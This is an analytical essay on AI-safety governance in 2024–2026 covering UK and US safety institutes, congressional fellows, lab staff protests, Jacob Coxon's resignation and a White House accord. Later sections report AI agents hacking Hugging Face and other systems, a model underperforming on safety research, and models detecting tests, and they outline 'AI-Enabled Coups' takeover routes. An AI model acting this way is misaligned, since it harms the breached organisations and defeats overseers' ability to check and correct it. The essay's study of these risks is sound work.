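Sunak lost the July 2024 election to Keir Starmer's Labour Party. Labour kept the institute and in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), saying it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons rather than bias or freedom of speech. Starmer's government also made Leung the prime minister's adviser on AI. Andy Burnham later replaced Starmer, and in a speech on 30 November 2026 he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

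| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the country since 2023 | Biden, Trump | Sunak, Starmer, Burnham |
| Changes of governing party | One | One |
| Budget in 2026 | $10 million | About $80 million |
| Word that replaced "safety" in 2025 | Standards | Security |
| Legal power to stop a release | None | None |

Only one handover among the three prime ministers was between parties. The comparison is therefore between one change of government in each country, so any explanation has to be tentative.

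Staff quality probably doesn't explain why the two institutes fared differently. Christiano was at least as eminent in AI safety as anyone the British hired, and Burns came from the same labs as Leung and Irving. If the institutes had swapped senior staff in 2024, Trump would still have repealed Biden's order, and the White House would still have distrusted anyone from Anthropic.

Civil-service rules explain part of the difference. Most British civil servants must win their posts on merit and serve whichever party is in power, and ministers can't dismiss them because of where they used to work. American career officials have similar protections, and the study of federal personnel records found that their turnover does not follow changes in the president's party. The director of CAISI had no such protection in practice. But the rules protect individual staff far better than institutions. No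 Act of Parliament established UK AISI, so ministers could close it and move its staff to other work.

They had little reason to, because the parties never fought over the institute. Conservatives founded it and Labour wanted credit for strengthening it. In the United States, the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so anything connected with the order started the next presidency at a disadvantage. Britain also has less to lose, because most of the companies whose models it tests are American. The expense and delay fall mainly on businesses abroad, while Britain gains influence it would not otherwise have.

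The American institute had less money than the British one from the start. In March 2024, while Biden was president, The Daily Beast reported that the Senate's Democratic leader had promised the American institute $10 million and that NIST was short of funds. The centre's budget two years later was the same $10 million. Neither party in Congress had ever funded it well, so its lack of money did not begin with Trump. The British institute's exemption from civil-service pay limits widened the gap.

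Finally, the head of government matters more in Washington than in London, as Mukunda's theory of leader filtration predicts. Trump could remove a director within days and give the work to a new force of his own without having to persuade many colleagues, while a British prime minister needs the support of a cabinet and a party. One change of party in each country only weakly confirms the theory, though the result could easily have gone the other way.

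The British institute has survived, but it doesn't have much power. It tests models because companies let it. Labour promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models, but there was still no AI bill by December 2026, and Burnham wanted international principles first. British officials may have kept their influence partly because they never had enough to burden anyone much. By contrast, Lutnick, who had no background in AI safety, took two of the world's most capable models off the market with one letter.

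### What legislative fellows changed

Congress can pass laws that outlast a president, so the fellows in its offices may be important. There is little evidence about what they have changed, and most of it comes from the fellowship programmes or their critics.

The Horizon Institute has published profiles of two fellows who worked on export controls. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". The other, at the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, studied whether they could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government, according to the Washington Examiner. The profiles show that the fellows worked on relevant subjects and that their hosts liked them, but not that either fellow changed a decision or the wording of a law.

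The most promising case is still the office of Senator Jim Banks. While the office had a Horizon fellow, it wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China, and Banks then introduced the GAIN AI Act. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text that December. Even if the fellow wrote every word, the visible result was a proposal that failed that year. Banks also needed little persuading, since the Carnegie Endowment names him among the Republicans who were already responding to arguments about competition with China in 2022.

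Critics worry that fellows might influence policy. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies in which their funders have a stake. Cruz raised similar concerns about federal agencies that take AI staff from outside organisations in another letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published. Neither named a provision that a fellow had changed, so the size of the influence remains unknown. Their complaint can still be valid, because an arrangement can be improper even if it has had no effect.

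Researchers could measure the fellows' effect by comparing the bills, amendments and hearing questions of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that narrowly missed out. Every year more offices probably want a fellow than get one, and some lose their first choice to another host for reasons that have little to do with policy. If the two groups behaved alike, fellows would mostly be doing work that other aides would have done. If offices with fellows took up AI risk earlier, or wrote provisions that survived into law, that would be the first good evidence that the programme has an effect.

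Horizon may soon provide more cases to study. In 2026 it launched a fellowship to move experienced people quickly into federal offices short of AI expertise, as it announced in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

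## Resigning, speaking out and the falling need for staff

Fellows, officials and safety researchers try to change an organisation from the inside. They can also protest in public or leave, as many people at the frontier labs did in 2026.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman described these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone who dislikes what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. Managers also listen more carefully to someone who might quit. But the people who care most are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses the people most likely to complain.

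Hirschman also worried about people who stay too long. He noted that American officials who doubted the Vietnam War hardly ever resigned in public protest. Colleagues treated them as the resident doubters, which made their objections predictable and easy to ignore. The doubters could always find a public-spirited reason to stay, because the worse the policy became, the more harm a successor might do. A safety researcher at a careless lab could justify staying for years in the same way.

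OpenAI ignored internal staff warnings about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to a New York Times report based on company emails and cited in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Executives had wanted faster testing. Staff also found it hard to speak publicly. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

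Early in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies not to loosen limits on military AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway, but claimed to have kept similar limits. The letter may have helped secure those limits, or OpenAI may have wanted them already.

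### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

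A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved that evening has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives a count by company from the first evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
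| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's share was three times OpenAI's, which is to be expected, since its founders hired people who shared their worries. But employees took little risk by signing, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed too, and both companies endorsed the statement. The employees were addressing the government with their employers' approval, and they asked nothing of the employers.

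Concern had also spread well beyond effective altruism. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was by then working at OpenAI, also signed. Richard Ngo had predicted in 2024 that competent people would start worrying about AI as the evidence grew, whether or not anyone had selected them for that concern.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, called the statement's mild wording "softpedaling". He objected that phrases like "emerging risks" could mean either today's escapes or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was worthwhile because it let people with very different views sign. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2040*, became more optimistic that governments and companies would choose one of the safer plans.

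### A resignation with 100 million views

Jacob Coxon was a 27-year-old engineer who had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had worked on GPT-4o at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic for its reputation for safety. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he switched to safety research a week before he quit.

He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He also thought a gamble like this shouldn't begin in a private company's chat channels. According to the extract in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali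 je dao otkaz*, he was hopeful about agreements between American labs but thought that preventing a global race might require something with serious downsides, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon made no specific accusation of misconduct. He told Curi and Caputo that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still held some in OpenAI.

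Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. By comparison, Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI when he resigned in 2024 got 6.1 million, and the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about one million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence.

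Coxon's case is hard to explain with theories of placement. He held no safety post until his last week, had no formal say in any important decision and was not well known. Yet he may have changed the public argument more in one evening than most safety staff had in years of careful work inside the labs.

### Did it matter that he had been inside?

People probably listened partly because Coxon came from a frontier lab, which defenders of placement can cite in its favour. Campaigners who have never worked with the people building AI can argue that it is dangerous, but they cannot report that those people are frightened in private.

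Coxon's insider status can't be the whole explanation, because Leike and Sharma were insiders too. Leike had jointly led OpenAI's best-known safety team, and Sharma had led a research team at the company Coxon left. Both were more senior than Coxon and had more direct knowledge of safety work, yet Leike's post drew about a sixteenth of the attention Coxon got, and Sharma's about a hundredth.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Sam Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation. If Newport is right, the resignation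 worked because people who had stayed at Anthropic publicly confirmed what Coxon said, and their jobs made them more credible.

Timing also helped. Lichtenberg points out that in February and March 2026 most Americans had turned against new data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. By September, polls found that at least 71% opposed having one nearby. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. A post that gets slightly more attention than usual in its first hour can start one. The number of views is therefore poor evidence that Coxon was right or that the next person to resign would get the same response.

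Earlier attempts suggest that the result would be hard to repeat. Lichtenberg lists four earlier safety-motivated departures and mass statements since 2023, none of which had a comparable reach. Mowshowitz reports that soon after Coxon, Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. His departure may not stop that work, since Google can presumably hire another chip designer.

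People give up the least by resigning when they have little influence and their work makes AI more powerful. Coxon gave up some shares but had almost no say over Anthropic's decisions. Paul Christiano, who has a vote on the OpenAI committee that can stop a release, would give up much more. He can also resign only once, and after that the committee would no longer need to consider what he might do.

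### From the resignation to the accord

The order of events makes it tempting to credit Coxon with everything that came after him:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 4 August | Labs and officials meet at the White House and agree on a voluntary framework for government review of models |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training |
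| 3 September | Sponsors of state AI laws call the summer's incidents a "warning shot" |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |

Five of these events came before Coxon resigned. Nolan (2026) covered the August meeting, and the lawmakers' warning is in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) was already describing a historic tipping point. Coxon wrote that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made deals between American labs more feasible. Without that attack, his post might have done no better than Sharma's.

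Amodei also came to the position in his essay gradually. Anthropic had called in early June for the industry to slow or suspend development, and he had signed the July letter. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him as saying that "over the last few months" he had become convinced that more prudence was needed. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

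He proposed three steps: labs would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anderson Morris notes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that this was not a call for a pause. Anthropic committed only to the first step, giving evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

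Amodei also had a commercial reason to publish. An analyst said in TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that investors in Anthropic's coming IPO were being asked to pay for its credibility on safety. Coxon had just damaged that credibility, so he probably affected the essay's timing more than its argument. Dated drafts would show whether Amodei had begun the essay before 8 September and whether it already included the promise about evaluators.

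The accord of 29 September included much less than Amodei wanted. Its text, quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, commits the companies to controls and audits but does not limit the pace of development. The signatories promised to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this wording to the break-ins that three of them had disclosed. The provision for an independent auditor resembles Amodei's first step, although the industry had wanted outside assessors for some time.

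Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that many evaluators' ties to effective altruism had nearly made outside testing unacceptable to the administration. The administration probably shifted because the politics had changed. An election was five weeks away, and more than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac University pollsters they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Coxon very likely contributed to that rise, along with the hacks and everyone who repeated his warning.

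Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The White House published the first deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to have a team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards and should aim to hold a board committee meeting. None of these deadlines requires an auditor to finish any work. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord a positive step that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One is what happens to a company that ignores it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive their customers, so a company that publicly broke its promise might face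 consequences, but Trump left the commission out when he listed agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### When a lab can manage without its staff

Employees have influence over a lab partly because it needs their work. That need let OpenAI's staff force Altman's return in 2023. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies, and "Pacing the Frontier" warns that AI might soon do its signatories' research as well.

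How quickly their influence falls depends on whether people remain a bottleneck. Suppose half a lab's staff walk out. In the middle column of this invented example, AI can carry on with its share of the work alone. In the right-hand column, every project still needs some human decisions:

| Share of work AI does | Output lost if AI can carry on alone | Output lost if every project needs people |
|---|---|---|
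| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 50% |
| 98% | 1% | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Labs in late 2026 are probably somewhere between the two columns, since people still choose most of what to build. If labs are closer to the right-hand column, staff could keep nearly all their bargaining power and then lose it quickly, with very little warning. People who plan to spend several more years building credibility before using that power may therefore wait too long.

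Coxon's influence came from describing what his colleagues believed, which Anthropic couldn't stop him from doing. He had been there for four months, and the company hardly needed his labour. Staff could still speak out in this way after automation, as long as some people still see what happens inside the lab. But a lab run by thirty people and a very large number of AI agents would have few potential witnesses, and its managers could choose all thirty for their discretion.

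Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explore the most extreme consequence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. If AI systems can do these jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation, and their ability to refuse no longer protects people from tyranny.

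"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person, and that model could pass its loyalty on to the successors it helped build. Or a few people at a lab could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons at a scale no opponent could match. A head of state or a lab's chief executive could attempt a takeover in these ways.

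AI does not have to replace everyone at once for this to be dangerous, but for now anyone trying to seize power needs people to guard buildings and run power stations. Courts, rival labs and chip suppliers could also obstruct them. The argument applies sooner inside a lab, where nearly all the work happens on computers.

### Principles written for AI workers

If AI systems replace staff, the principles their developers train into them could provide some of the restraint that staff once did. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing the character and priorities it wants the model to have. OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose but puts more emphasis on carrying out what people intend, within limits the company sets.

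Anthropic's constitution addresses the problem Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise. It says that seizing power illegitimately has traditionally taken "many hands", and asks Claude to think of itself as one of them and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Amanda Askell wrote most of the document, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it, and Holden Karnofsky commented on drafts. Their placement could be the most influential of all, because a few people can try to give the same norm to every copy of a model, while a rule for human staff has to survive hiring, training and office politics.

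Their counterfactual effect is smaller than that suggests. OpenAI wrote its own document without them, and almost any author would have told a model not to help with biological weapons. An author chosen for commercial experience might have left out the passage about refusing Anthropic, so these authors made a difference mainly through passages like that one.

These norms have weaknesses that human ones don't. Anthropic can rewrite the constitution at any time, and the constitution applies only to the general-purpose models that Anthropic offers widely, so specialised models could have other rules. Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. If a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. If it needs 100 copies of one model that all make the same choice, the chance is 5%. Real copies vary with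 their instructions, so the true figure would fall between the two. A leader could also keep rewording a request until the model complied.

An AI worker can't do what Coxon did, either. Claude can't quit. Its constitution lets it object openly and decline a task, but Anthropic wants it, for now, to rule out escaping human control or leaking information without authorisation. Anthropic has good reasons to ask this, since a model that leaks on its own judgement could be badly wrong.

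### How well models follow them

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models a large set of requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and profit. The models differed significantly on more than 70,000 of them. Where OpenAI's models disagreed most with one another, they broke the Model Spec far more often. Part of the problem was that the Spec contradicted itself or didn't cover the case. These models are all old now, but later ones have failed more seriously. By September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which it blamed partly on the models' own reckless reasoning.

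In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turned out to underperform on safety research tasks, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #194*. A lab that relied on AI for its safety research and had few people left to check the results might have trouble noticing such underperformance.

None of this shows whether a model would refuse to help its own developer's leaders take power. Researchers can stage such a request, but Coxon told Curi and Caputo that models can now detect when they are being tested, so a refusal in a test might not mean the model would refuse a real request. Evaluators would learn more by examining how a lab trained the model and whether anyone inside has a version without the published principles. They might be able to do that at Anthropic, where Amodei promised evaluators the same access as an employee. Auditors under the White House accord will check controls on hacking and on biological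 and chemical threats, but the accord does not mention whom a model obeys.
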